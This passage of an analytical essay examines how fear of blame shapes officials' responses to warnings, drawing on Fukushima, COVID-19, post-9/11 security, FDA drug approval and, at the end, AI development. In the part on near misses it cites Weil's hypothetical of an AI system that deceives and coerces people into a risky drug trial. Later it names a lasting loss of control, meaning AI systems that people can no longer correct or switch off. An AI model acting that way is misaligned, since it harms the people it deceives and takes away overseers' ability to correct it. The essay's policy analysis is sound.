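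This reasoning gives executives an incentive to delay. An executive who receives an alarming estimate can send it to a learned society, and the request then becomes evidence that the science was unsettled. He may do even better by never commissioning an estimate, since TEPCO's own figure of 15.7 metres was central to the case against the four. But none of them could have known in 2008 that the courts would eventually clear them. The criminal case ended 14 years after the accident, and the four spent almost three years under an order to pay a sum that no individual could pay. Shimizu also lost his post as president. He announced his resignation about two months after the accident, when the company had to show that somebody was taking responsibility, long before any judge ruled on foreseeability.

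### Why the Japanese state did not pay

A parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that Fukushima was a "manmade disaster" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). But the commission traced the root causes to the organisational and regulatory system, and the courts have made only TEPCO compensate evacuees. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable. In January 2026 it dismissed appeals in nine more lawsuits by evacuees, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. That September an Osaka court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to 103 people and again found the state not liable (Jiji Press' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026)).

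The state won with a defence that did not depend on foreseeability. The Tokyo High Court (January 2024) held that even if the industry minister could have foreseen the tsunami, nobody had established that using his powers would have prevented the accident. For instance, TEPCO might have built a sea wall to the wrong specification, and the water would still have come in.

The regulator can't easily use this defence if her only option is to close the plants, since a closed plant probably can't have the accident. She could use it if her realistic options were inspections or new safety rules. The defence is particularly convenient for a novel risk, because no earlier accident has shown which precautions work. The formula leaves out this way of escaping blame for a miss.

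Here too, officials could lose their jobs even if the courts did not order the state to pay damages. In August 2011 Japan's industry minister announced that he was replacing three senior officials responsible for nuclear power.

### Who answered for COVID-19

COVID-19 was a new disease, but pandemics were a familiar danger and many governments had plans for one. COVID-19 is therefore a weaker test of whether novelty excuses a miss than officials' use of the word "unprecedented" suggests. It is still useful for this question because many governments faced the same virus within a few months.

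| Country | What happened to the national leader | Criminal cases over the response |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost the 2022 election | A Senate commission recommended charges against him in 2021 |
| France | Emmanuel Macron won re-election in 2022 | Judges ended a case against three former ministers without a trial in 2025 |
| Italy | Giuseppe Conte left office in 2021 after a coalition partner withdrew | Judges dismissed the case against Conte and his health minister in 2023 |
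| New Zealand | Jacinda Ardern won a parliamentary majority in October 2020 | None against ministers |
| Slovakia | Igor Matovič resigned in 2021 after secretly buying a Russian vaccine | Police closed the case in January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Boris Johnson resigned in 2022 after several scandals, including parties during lockdown | None against ministers for acting too late |
| United States | Donald Trump lost in 2020 and won in 2024 | None against him |

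Voters had other reasons for all these choices, and the election results were mixed. Ardern's victory fits the formula best. She had closed the borders early, and New Zealanders could see from the death tolls abroad what they had probably avoided, evidence that is missing in most disasters.

Several of those who lost office lost it for reasons other than acting too late. Matt Hancock, the British health secretary, resigned in June 2021 after a newspaper published pictures of him breaking his own distancing rules. In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro dismissed his health minister, Luiz Henrique Mandetta, in April 2020 after Mandetta defended social distancing against him, so Mandetta was punished for wanting to do more. The clearest dismissals for failing to contain the outbreak came in China, where the Communist Party replaced its leaders in Hubei province and in Wuhan in February 2020. Those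 leaders ran the places where the outbreak began, and the national government, which faced no competitive elections, had its own reasons to make the failure look local.

The French case shows most clearly what the law requires. Investigating judges charged Agnès Buzyn, health minister until February 2020, with endangering lives. France's highest court of appeal annulled the charge in January 2023. The offence requires breaching a specific duty of care or safety set out in law or regulations, and the court found no such duty in the texts the charge relied on. The Valencia court had reasoned similarly about Carlos Mazón. Because the charge against Buzyn failed for lack of a written duty, it would have failed even if there had been many similar pandemics before COVID-19.

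In Slovakia the novelty of the situation seems to have mattered more. The prosecutor general opened a case in early 2023 over excess deaths in the pandemic. According to Refresher's *COVID-19*, a lawyer who had filed a complaint reported that police closed the case because the authorities had acted on the information, knowledge and experience available at the time. The lawyer said he would challenge the decision. This standard protects officials who acted reasonably on poor information, but it gives less protection to someone like the regulator, who has a written estimate and does not act on it.

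Inquiries have had longer to work than voters or police, but they seldom remove anyone. Alaszewski (2024), in *Hindsight*, describes public inquiries as a way to find failures and allocate blame after a disaster, and notes that governments are often reluctant to appoint them because doing so admits failure. Ireland chose an evaluation panel that cannot compel anyone to attend or hand over documents (The Irish Times, *Covid inquiry to conclude work before the end of the year*, 2026). Britain's inquiry can compel both, but by law it cannot rule on anyone's civil or criminal liability.

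In July 2026 Heather Hallett, chair of the British Covid inquiry, reported on the purchase of protective equipment. Bir (2026), in *Boris Johnson’s government wasted billions on PPE during COVID-19 pandemic, inquiry says*, quotes her finding that Britain entered the pandemic with too small a stockpile and with plans that nobody had stress-tested. The government then spent about £14.9 billion on equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it. Officials had to improvise because of the lack of planning, which fuelled the waste and damaged public trust (Whitehead, 2026, *UK entered pandemic unprepared and wasted billions, Covid inquiry finds*).

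The failure to prepare had built up over years under several health secretaries, none of whom had made a single decision to leave the country unprotected. The purchases were recent, expensive and easy to connect with Johnson's government. Spreading responsibility for a miss across successive officeholders can protect each of them even better than spreading it among colleagues, because most have left by the time anyone looks for someone to blame. An official who inherits a danger may then be blamed more for responding hurriedly than her predecessors are for ignoring it.

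### What excuses a miss

Novelty alone is a weak excuse. Bush and Rice claimed novelty although warnings were on record, and the CIA's leaders protected their officers on other grounds. Shimizu left TEPCO before any court had considered whether he could have foreseen the tsunami. The experiments suggest that people disregard how unlikely a harm was once it has occurred, although they offer little evidence about dangers with no precedent. When novelty helps an official, it mostly does so by making a warning easier to dispute.

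Having no recorded warning should be a better excuse, but none of these cases really tests that, since investigators found warnings every time. When experts dispute a recorded warning, decision-makers have some protection in court but less against losing their job, because a minister or a company can replace someone without proving that they could have foreseen anything.

People appear to be protected most reliably when no named person had a duty to act. This helped Buzyn and Mazón in court, and the spread of responsibility helped the CIA's officers with their own directors. But a junior employee who read one cable among sixty is safer than the head of an agency whose legal powers cover exactly the activity that went wrong.

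Someone who wants to estimate the blame for a miss in a new case can therefore ask:

1. Did a dated warning reach this person, or only her organisation?
2. Had an official body accepted it, or could she cite experts who disagreed?
3. Did a law or a job description give her both the duty and the power to act?
4. Could critics show that an action open to her would have prevented the disaster?
5. How many others, including her predecessors, could she plausibly share the blame with?
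6. Who would decide whether to investigate, and would that person gain by protecting her or by sacrificing her?

Most of these count against the regulator. Her scientists have written to her, she has the power to close plants, and closing the plant would have prevented the accident. Her main protection is that the scientists disagree, which would help her more against a prosecutor than against a minister looking for someone to dismiss.

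It makes sense to estimate those two dangers separately. Suppose losing her post and reputation is a loss of 5 units for her and a conviction is another 5, so M is still 10. If a miss gives her a 60% chance of the first and a 10% chance of the second, her expected loss after a miss is 3.5 units. With F at 1, e at 0.1 and everyone surviving, the threshold is about 28%. That is well below the 48% for a novel hazard with shared responsibility, because her role is easy to identify, but still far above her staff's estimate of 5%.

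## Catastrophes that leave no one to assign blame

The regulator with the forty plants can expect an inquiry after an accident. If an official ignores a warning of a disaster that would leave nobody able to investigate, she has no inquiry to fear, so she has one less reason to act on the most serious warnings.

### Why people neglect rare catastrophes

In a tragedy of the commons, people who share a pasture or a fishery each gain by taking too much, and together they ruin it. Societies can overcome the problem because they learn from experience to act together. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argued that societies can't learn this way from rare global catastrophes. He considered this, rather than uncertainty, the best reason to take precautions early. He attributed the neglect of these risks to the unavailability heuristic, mass numbing and underdeterrence.

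Unavailability makes a danger without examples seem remote, because people judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind. Mass numbing means that concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a threat to a billion people doesn't feel a thousand times worse than a threat to a million.

Both of these affect blame, though neither is about blame itself. Voters who can't picture a danger will probably be harsher on someone who closes an industry to prevent it. And if their anger stops growing as the death toll rises, the blame for failing to prevent a catastrophe will stop growing too.

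Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, whereas the public usually worries more about dangers it has experienced. An official who follows expert advice may then face voters who don't share the concern. But people sometimes neglect routine risks and overstate rare ones that they dread, according to research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others that Wiener (2005) had cited in a book review eleven years earlier.

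Wiener suggested the name "tragedy of the uncommons" in a review of several books, for the subject of one of them, Richard Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Posner, an American judge who helped to found the economic analysis of law, used a threshold for catastrophe so high that it excluded the 1918 influenza pandemic. He concentrated on asteroids, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and a particle-accelerator accident that might destroy the Earth. According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), he left out superintelligent machines because he thought they were decades of scientific progress away.

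Posner attributed the neglect of these dangers mostly to psychology. He called them "too weird for most people to take seriously" in a talk summarised in RFF's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005). According to Stone's *Anti-Prognostication* (2005), Posner also thought false prophecies of doom had taught people to stop listening. Parson was persuaded that the four risks should be taken more seriously, but thought the case rested on a separate argument for each risk rather than on the general method Posner claimed to offer.

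### How punishment loses its hold

Underdeterrence is the only one of the three causes that directly concerns blame. Future punishment influences an official today only if she expects four conditions to hold after the disaster, and a bad enough disaster removes all of them. Someone who wants an answer must survive, and records or witnesses must connect her with the warning. A court, an electorate or an employer must still have power over her, and she must be alive with something left to lose.

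As catastrophes get larger, courts are the first to lose their power, at least over companies. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the American law professor Gabriel Weil described three kinds of harm that no lawsuit can compensate: extinction, disruption so severe that the legal system stops working, and damage that neither the company nor its insurer can pay for. The third happens at a much smaller scale than the other two. Weil said insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that at $10 million a life this would cover about 1,000 deaths. Once the damages are enough to bankrupt a company, further deaths cost its owners nothing more.

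Posner (2010), in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)*, had already concluded that, in general, the graver an injury is, the more likely deterrence is to fail, because those who cause it can't pay. He also doubted that lawsuits could do much about officials' mistakes. He thought errors by Federal Reserve chairmen Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke had contributed substantially to the financial collapse of 2008, but that the threat of being sued would probably not have prevented those errors.

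An official mainly fears losing her post, so bankruptcy matters less to her. A government can dismiss her after a disaster of any size, as long as the government survives. Voters can remove the whole government if they can still hold an election, but the threat of removal means little if the catastrophe would eliminate the office anyway. Her reputation may outlast courts and elections, because it depends only on survivors who remember her.

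An official who acts against a disaster that was never coming can still be blamed, because all her critics are alive. So as the possible disaster gets worse, the expected blame for missing it can fall to nothing, because fewer people would survive to assign it, while the blame for acting unnecessarily stays the same. Posner's book put the loss from human extinction at no less than $600 trillion, even valuing each of 12 billion present and future lives at only $50,000, yet an official who failed to prevent it would face no blame.

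### Splitting a risk into survivable and terminal parts

Few catastrophes would leave no one to assign blame. Covid-19 had killed an estimated 22 million people when Phillips-Robins (2022) wrote *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, yet courts and elections carried on. Phillips-Robins also points out that several dangers that could end humanity, such as biological weapons and nuclear war, could cause lesser catastrophes too, and that policies against those will generally also guard against extinction. If so, an official who fears blame for a lesser catastrophe may help prevent extinction without meaning to.

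We can't learn from history how often that would work, because however likely extinction is, people looking back will only find disasters that left survivors. To work out what share of catastrophes would leave survivors, we have to estimate each danger.

Suppose a health minister must decide whether to close a laboratory that modifies viruses. Her advisers put the chance of a catastrophic leak at 25%. A leak might cause a *survivable* pandemic, after which courts and voters could still act, or a *terminal* one, after which nobody could hold her responsible. As before, we score the harm to her as 1 unit for a false alarm and 10 for being blamed for a miss. We assume an even chance that survivors would hold her responsible for a leak, and a one-in-ten chance that, after closing the laboratory, she could prove the danger had been real. These numbers are invented.

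| Chance of a survivable pandemic | Chance of a terminal one | Expected blame for waiting | Expected blame for closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 1.25 | 0.98 |
| 15% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 0.98 |

The blame for waiting is 10 × 0.5 times the chance of a survivable catastrophe, and the chance of a terminal one adds nothing. If the whole 25% risk is survivable, a minister who wants to avoid blame will close the laboratory. If 10 of those 25 percentage points are terminal, she will leave it open, although the world is in more danger. With these numbers, closing minimises her blame only when the survivable part exceeds about 19.5%. The probability should therefore be split into survivable and terminal parts before the threshold formula is applied to such a risk.

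The prospect of blame from survivors thus gives a real incentive to act when the survivable part of the risk is large and the same measure prevents both kinds of disaster. If the measures differ, the incentive is misleading. A vaccine that stopped every survivable pandemic but no terminal one would remove all the minister's expected blame for a miss and leave the terminal risk unchanged, while a precaution that worked only against the terminal risk would remove none of her expected blame. A change in the laboratory's work that turned 5 points of survivable risk into terminal risk would make the danger worse, yet it would reduce her expected blame for waiting in the middle row from 0.75 to 0.50.

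### If the decision-maker would die too

If the minister thinks dying would be 50 times as bad for her as a false alarm, the 10% terminal risk in the middle row makes waiting 5 units worse for her. That easily outweighs the 0.98 units of blame for closing.

But this calculation assumes that closing her laboratory would remove the danger. If fifty countries ran similar laboratories that posed equal risks, closing hers would cut the terminal risk only from 10% to 9.8%. That reduction is worth 0.1 units to her, while the blame for closing would hardly change. Her expected blame for a survivable pandemic would also be smaller, because the leak would probably come from another laboratory. For fear of death alone to outweigh the blame for closing, her decision would have to reduce the terminal risk by about two percentage points.

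All fifty ministers could make the same calculation and leave their laboratories open, even though each would prefer that all of them closed. Economists call this free-riding on a public good, and Phillips-Robins lists it among the explanations for neglect. A binding agreement could restore the motive to close the laboratories by making each minister's choice affect the whole risk. Without one, the prospect of dying with everyone else deters somebody who controls a small part of the danger much less than somebody who controls all of it.

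Even sole control doesn't make a person as careful as the public would want. Weil observed that people who destroyed the world would die too, but that their own deaths would be a smaller loss than eight billion lives and all future civilisation. Someone might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying in return for great wealth or fame. If everyone else would die too, that person would be accepting eight million expected deaths.

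Fear of death, like fear of blame, works only on an official who believes the warning.

### Punishing near misses

If the worst outcome would leave no court to award damages and no company to pay them, a court could act earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposed doing this with punitive damages, which go beyond what victims need as compensation. In his hypothetical example, an AI system deceives and coerces people into joining a risky drug trial, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so the company must pay that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million per victim.

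American law makes this difficult. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the compensation, such as the 200 in Weil's example. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change both rules. He also accepts that juries would estimate the risk badly, but argues that this matters little so long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low, because a company's behaviour depends on what it expects to pay.

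A harder problem is that some catastrophes may come without a smaller accident first. Weil concedes that his proposal works poorly if such "warning shots" are unlikely, and has said that liability deters only large incidents associated with likelier small ones. For example, if a company expected only a one-in-ten chance of ever facing the drug-trial lawsuit, its expected punitive payment would be $200 million for a risk that costs society $2 billion. The court would have to award $20 billion, twice the usual limit of insurance, to make up the difference.

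The proposal also applies to companies, and Posner's doubts about suing officials would still apply. A parliament could dismiss an agency's head after a near miss without a lawsuit. But it would first have to see the near miss as evidence of danger, and people often take near misses as a sign that the precautions worked.

For harms that could be catastrophic, Posner preferred rules that apply before anyone gets hurt, such as building codes and the testing of new drugs. Offenders can be punished long before a disaster, and the punishment can be light because they have only created a risk. A rule could also require a named official to inspect a laboratory, so that she could lose her post for failing to inspect it, before a pandemic that would leave no one to dismiss her.

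Weil objects that nobody yet knows which steps would make advanced AI safe, so regulators can't write rules that would ensure it. He would rather make companies liable and let them work out which precautions to take. But politicians would have to introduce either rules or liability before the disaster, and those who do may face the same complaints about unnecessary cost as the minister who closes a laboratory.

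### Duty and how people will be remembered

Officials care about more than avoiding punishment, as the staff of the Center for Disease Control showed in 1976. A sense of duty like theirs can motivate officials even when fear of blame can't because no one would survive to praise or condemn them.

The wish to be remembered well differs from the fear of an inquiry, though people often mention them together, because it can extend an official's concern beyond her time in office and even beyond her death. It therefore helps when a catastrophe may fall in a successor's term. But neither motive works for a disaster that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to hold an inquiry or remember her.

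A sense of duty would lead some officials to act on a warning of extinction, but it gives little assurance that the official who receives the warning will. She may feel a stronger duty to the workers who would lose their jobs, or to a law that doesn't clearly allow her to act. If she finds the danger too strange to believe, she won't feel any duty to prevent it. Conscience also varies between officials, and governments have inquiries and courts partly for those whose conscience isn't enough.

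### Extinction, collapse and loss of control

A disaster can be terminal for blame without killing everyone. Three outcomes leave the official in quite different positions.

| Outcome | Who could blame her | What she might expect for herself |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody | Death |
| Collapse of civilisation | Survivors, without working courts or elections | Death, hardship or revenge |
| Lasting loss of control | Most people, but without the power to act | Possibly a long and comfortable life |

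After a collapse, survivors might know which decision-maker had ignored the warning and might punish her without a trial. More likely, they would be looking for food and would have few records and no easy way to find her. If civilisation recovered, historians could still condemn her, so concern for her reputation would matter more than it would under extinction.

A lasting loss of control could mean a dictatorship that nobody can remove, or AI systems that people can no longer correct or switch off. Myanmar after Cyclone Nargis is a partial comparison. Millions of people survived but had no means of punishing the generals, though in a lasting loss of control that inability would be permanent. Counting survivors would therefore greatly overstate the official's risk of punishment, so *s* in the threshold formula has to mean the chance that people keep the power to hold her responsible.

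Fear of death may not push an official to act either, because she might expect to live through the change, and even to prosper if those in control found her useful. Her reputation would depend on what they allowed people to write. Fear of living in the resulting world might still move her to act, but she would have less to fear than the public if she expected to be among the favoured few.

How quickly control disappeared would also matter. If it disappeared in a day, nobody could punish the official afterwards. If it took several years, courts and voters would still have some power in the early stages, though they might not recognise what was happening until they had lost that power.

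## When fear of blame produces too much action

A disaster that leaves voters, courts and newspapers able to blame officials can make those officials do too much to prevent the next one. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, estimated that extra domestic security cost the United States more than a trillion dollars in the ten years after 11 September 2001, excluding the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. The total includes government and private spending, as well as indirect costs such as airport delays. They concluded that most of the new measures cost more than they were worth, some of them far more. If that is right, and officials adopted the measures partly to protect themselves from blame, then fear of blame led to too much action.

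### How many attacks the spending would have to stop

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy*, calculated the benefit of a security measure by multiplying the chance of a successful attack without the measure, the losses from such an attack, and the share of the risk that the measure removes. The chance of a successful attack is very hard to estimate, so they used break-even analysis, which calculates how likely attacks would have to be for the benefit to equal the cost.

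By 2009 American governments were spending about $75 billion a year more on homeland security than before the September 11 attacks. Mueller and Stewart assumed that older measures and a more alert public removed 50% of the risk, and that the extra money removed another 45%, an estimate they considered generous. For the extra spending to break even, there would have to be 1,667 successful attacks a year in the absence of any security, or more than four a day, each like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010. Those figures imply a loss of about $100 million per attack.

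Preventing much larger attacks would not easily justify the spending either. Mueller and Stewart assumed that an attack on the scale of 2001 costs $200 billion. At that cost, the extra spending breaks even only if such an attack would otherwise happen in five years out of six. Even a 10% yearly chance of a nuclear attack costing $1 trillion would justify only 60% of the extra spending. Mueller and Stewart argued that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should pay for tracking nuclear material, since most protective measures would do little against an atomic explosion.

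The method counts the attacks that would have happened with no security at all, so it already allows for the objection that attacks were rare because the spending worked.

### Why no official wants to relax a measure

Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows on why politicians find it hard to cut such spending. A politician who supported more security can say it worked if no attack comes, and can say the country needs still more if one does. A politician who wanted less can never prove he was right, and people will blame him for any later attack. In the threshold formula, F is close to zero for adding a security measure, as it was for the Y2K repairs.

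In an invented example, the head of airport security is considering dropping one of many checks, which would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 1.1%. If an attack happens, her chance of being held responsible is 10% with every check in place and 80% if she has dropped one, because journalists will connect the attack with her decision whether or not the check would have stopped it. With M at 10, dropping the check raises her expected blame from 0.01 to 0.088. The extra danger alone would have raised it only to 0.011, so nearly all of the increase comes from her being easier to blame. Millions of passengers would each save a few minutes without ever learning who she is.

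Both candidates in the 2004 presidential election seem to have felt this pressure. George W. Bush said the war on terror could not be won, and John Kerry said he wanted to reduce terrorism to a "nuisance". Each backed away from his remark after his opponents attacked it.

Mueller and Stewart suspect that politicians overestimate the political danger to themselves. Ronald Reagan won re-election after withdrawing American troops from Lebanon, where a bombing had killed 241 of them. Britain, Canada and Australia spent less than half as much on homeland security as the United States in proportion to their size, apparently without harming any politician's career. American passengers could carry short scissors onto planes again from late 2005, and the public accepted it, though an attempt to relax the rules further in 2013 was less successful. No terrorist exploited the 2005 change, so it doesn't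 show what would have happened to the officials responsible if one had.

### Public fear and honest uncertainty

Officials may also have spent so much because they believed the danger was great. By early intelligence estimates, 2,000 to 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the United States, and New York's mayor, Rudy Giuliani, later said that any security expert would have expected dozens more attacks. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, also give a strategic reason: threats of retaliation had restrained the Soviet Union, but they are much less useful against suicide attackers with no territory to defend.

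This explanation is weaker for later years. In 2005 the FBI admitted it had still not found a true al-Qaeda cell in the country. Yet federal spending on homeland security above the 2001 level rose from about $36 billion that year to $51 billion in 2009, after adjusting for inflation.

Public fear could still explain the increase. Mueller and Stewart describe a fear of terrorism so widespread that it persisted without new attacks, and compare it to the fear of American communists in the 1950s. A government that spends money on what frightens its voters may simply be representing them. The decision analysts surveyed by McGraw and colleagues also prioritized the attacks they would most blame the government for, although they were not at risk of losing office themselves. The spending figures show that blame and overspending occurred together, but not how much of the overspending came from officials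 protecting themselves.

### How a miss can lead to a false alarm

The evidence about intelligence analysts is more direct. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, studied why Israeli intelligence had overestimated Iraq's weapons. As Stern and Wiener report, he traced the mistake to a culture of punishing those responsible for intelligence failures, which Israel developed after failing to foresee the Yom Kippur War in 1973. Analysts learned that bleak assessments were safer for them, because they would be heroes if the danger was real and everyone would be too relieved to care if it wasn't.

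But Brom was describing advisers, who usually have little to lose by warning. The officials who act on a warning can lose much more.

American and British analysts also overestimated Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons before the 2003 invasion. Investigators later found no such weapons. The analysts had failed to foresee the September 11 attacks, and American intelligence had underestimated other countries' weapons programmes many times. Lord Butler's official British inquiry observed that the memory of past failures can make intelligence agencies overestimate the next threat.

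In *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment*, the political scientist Moshe Maor (2019) defines policy overreaction as a policy that imposes real or perceived social costs without offsetting real or perceived benefits. The invasion of Iraq meets this definition if it is judged as a way to remove dangerous weapons, because the war imposed social costs and there were no weapons to remove. A supporter might argue that the fall of a dictator offset those costs. Maor accepts that overreaction is partly a matter of interpretation. His definition can also include an action that averted a catastrophe but looked to the public like a response to a false alarm.

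Maor (2012), in *Policy overreaction*, attributed overreaction to overconfidence, while Maor (2021), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argued that leaders sometimes overreact on purpose, largely when they are vulnerable to voters. Iraq offers some support for the overconfidence explanation. The CIA's director called the case for finding weapons a "slam dunk", and a Senate committee found that analysts had treated ambiguous evidence as conclusive. The committee found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to exaggerate the weapons programmes. Stern and Wiener inferred that the analysts might have felt pressure from their own earlier mistakes. Fear of missing another threat probably contributed to the error, but how much is unknown.

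### Drug approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, can approve a harmful drug or hold back a useful one. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the free-market advocacy group FEE, argues that the agency suffers more for approving a harmful drug than for holding back a useful one. Newspapers can name the people a harmful drug killed, but not those who died waiting for a useful one, who make up an "invisible graveyard".

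Officials can be rewarded for refusing to approve a drug, as the case of thalidomide shows. The sedative was already on the market in Europe when a company applied in 1960 to sell it in the United States. The law let the company start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept objecting despite repeated pressure from the company. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected an estimated 10,000 children or more worldwide. President John F. Kennedy gave Kelsey an award the following year.

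Other countries had sold the drug, so everyone could see what she had prevented. An official who approves a good drug six months early also saves lives, but the patients seldom learn that they might have had to wait. Congress then changed the law so that a company had to prove a new drug worked, and the drug stayed off the market unless the FDA approved it.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) examined whether the usual standard of evidence is too strict. By convention, a trial may have at most a 2.5% chance of making a useless drug look effective. A stricter limit would keep out more useless drugs but also reject more good ones. Montazerhodjat and Lo weighed the two errors using American data on the burden of disease. For pancreatic cancer, which they treated as a terminal illness with no existing therapy, the limit that minimised expected harm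 was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the usual 2.5% was too lenient.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, cites this study to support its claim that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious. The pancreatic cancer result fits that claim, but the prostate cancer result does not, because an agency that mainly feared approving bad drugs would not be too lenient. Any single limit will be too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others, whatever motivates the officials who apply it.

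Patients can also draw attention to the harm that delay causes. In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. In 1992 the agency introduced a quicker route to approval for treatments of serious illnesses. Once the people waiting for a drug had organised, officials could also expect blame for refusing it.

### What a first disaster changes

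Fear of blame seems most likely to produce too much action when four conditions hold, and a novel risk usually doesn't meet most of them until it causes a disaster.

| Condition | Before the first disaster | After it |
|---|---|---|
| A vivid earlier event | Missing, unless people think of a similar disaster | Present |
| A named guardian | Often missing | More likely, because governments create or strengthen an agency |
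| Costs spread over many payers | Depends on the measure | Still depends on the measure |
| A default that already restrains | Usually missing | More likely, because new laws often follow |

Stern and Wiener explain that after a rare catastrophe, people who had neglected the danger tend to overestimate the chance of another. Before 2001, the US government had not made hijacking a priority because nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 1986. A vivid event of one kind can sometimes also increase fear of a different, novel risk. For example, mad cow disease made people more afraid of genetically modified food, although the two had no causal connection.

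After the attacks of 2001, the country also had a named guardian, the Department of Homeland Security. Its costs were easy to spread, since $75 billion a year is roughly $240 per American, much of it hidden in taxes. Costs don't have to be spread thinly if the law already restrains the activity, as when a regulator refuses a drug and one company loses a great deal. The regulator with the forty plants is a named guardian too, but she has neither advantage, because closing the plants would hurt a few people badly and the plants are already running.

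If the same process caused a terrible accident abroad, attributability might rise from 0.2 to 0.8, and the chance of proving that the danger was real from 0.1 to 0.5. If public fear also cut the blame for a false alarm from 1 to 0.2, the threshold would fall from 48% to about 2.5%. Her staff's estimate of 5% would then exceed the threshold, making closing the plants the safer choice for her.

Whether she would then act too readily depends on how many people an accident could kill. If it would kill 300,000, closing the plants is worthwhile for society once the probability of an accident exceeds about 0.3%, so she might still wait too long. But if it would kill 300, closure would cost five billion, which is more than the value of the lives saved even if the accident were certain. She might close the plants anyway, because 300 deaths are enough to end a career. Fear of blame can therefore lead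 to too much action against limited but frightening dangers, and still lead to too little against much larger ones.

### Whether blame protects the default

These cases suggest that fear of blame may favor the status quo rather than inaction as such. On this reading, the regulator leaves the plants open, the head of airport security keeps every check, and the FDA withholds an unproven drug because each wants to avoid making a change that people could blame for a disaster.

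The claim that fear of blame pushes officials towards the default depends on what counts as the default. If it means whatever the public expects an official to do, the claim fits every case and predicts nothing. The claim is testable if the default is what happens when nobody acts, but several cases then contradict it. Kelsey had to keep objecting to stop thalidomide from going on sale. In 1976 officials started a vaccination programme partly because they feared being blamed for doing nothing. After 2001 officials kept the old security measures and added new ones.

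The Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the 2001 attacks, is another test. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, so legislators could have ended them by doing nothing. Instead, they extended all sixteen, then made fourteen permanent in 2006 and repeatedly renewed the other two until 2020. Many legislators probably thought the powers were useful. But anyone who let them lapse would also have seemed to blame for relaxing a security measure, even though expiry was the legal default.

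The default reading therefore better explains why existing measures survive than why governments adopt new ones. It is most convincing when no recent disaster has changed what people expect of officials, as is usual with a novel risk.

Governments can also deliberately change the default. Stern and Wiener compare the Bush administration's demand that Iraq prove it had no forbidden weapons with environmental rules that make companies prove their products are safe. If a law required proof of safety before a plant could open, the regulator could prevent an accident by withholding permission, but politicians would have to pass that law before any accident had happened.

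## What decision-makers risk by slowing AI too early

American AI companies don't need the government's permission to train a more capable model, so development continues unless somebody stops it. Anyone who tries to stop it is in much the same position as the regulator with the forty plants, because the activity is already under way and the catastrophe has never happened. The time for deciding may also be getting shorter. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *AI acceleration* means progress that speeds up because AI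 systems do a growing share of AI research.

People in five kinds of office could slow it down.

| Who | What they could do | What they might lose if the danger proved unreal |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of an AI company | Delay a training run or a release | The company's lead, investors' confidence, perhaps the post |
| Company director | Refuse a launch or dismiss the chief executive | The board seat and a reputation for good judgement |
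| Regulator | Demand tests or block a model, if the law allows it | The post and the agency's standing |
| Legislator | Sponsor a law | Campaign money and the next election |
| President | Restrict training or negotiate a joint slowdown | Support, if voters blame the slowdown for lost growth or for China's gains |

American regulators have no general power to stop a training run, so the cases below concern the other four.

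Most of these people would face losses before anyone knew whether the danger was real. Rivals catch up during a pause, and opponents can run advertisements against a legislator as soon as she sponsors a bill. The threshold formula includes only the blame for an action that looks unnecessary afterwards. Adding an immediate loss, *c*, to the expected blame for acting changes the threshold to (c + F) / (a·s·M + e·F). For the novel hazard with shared responsibility, an immediate loss half as large as F raises the threshold from 48% to 71%. An immediate benefit of that size would instead lower it to 24%.

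### A mocked precaution and a failed dismissal

In February 2019 OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced a language model called GPT-2 that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers mocked the decision. Some thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger for publicity, and others complained that it was keeping a useful tool from scientists. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

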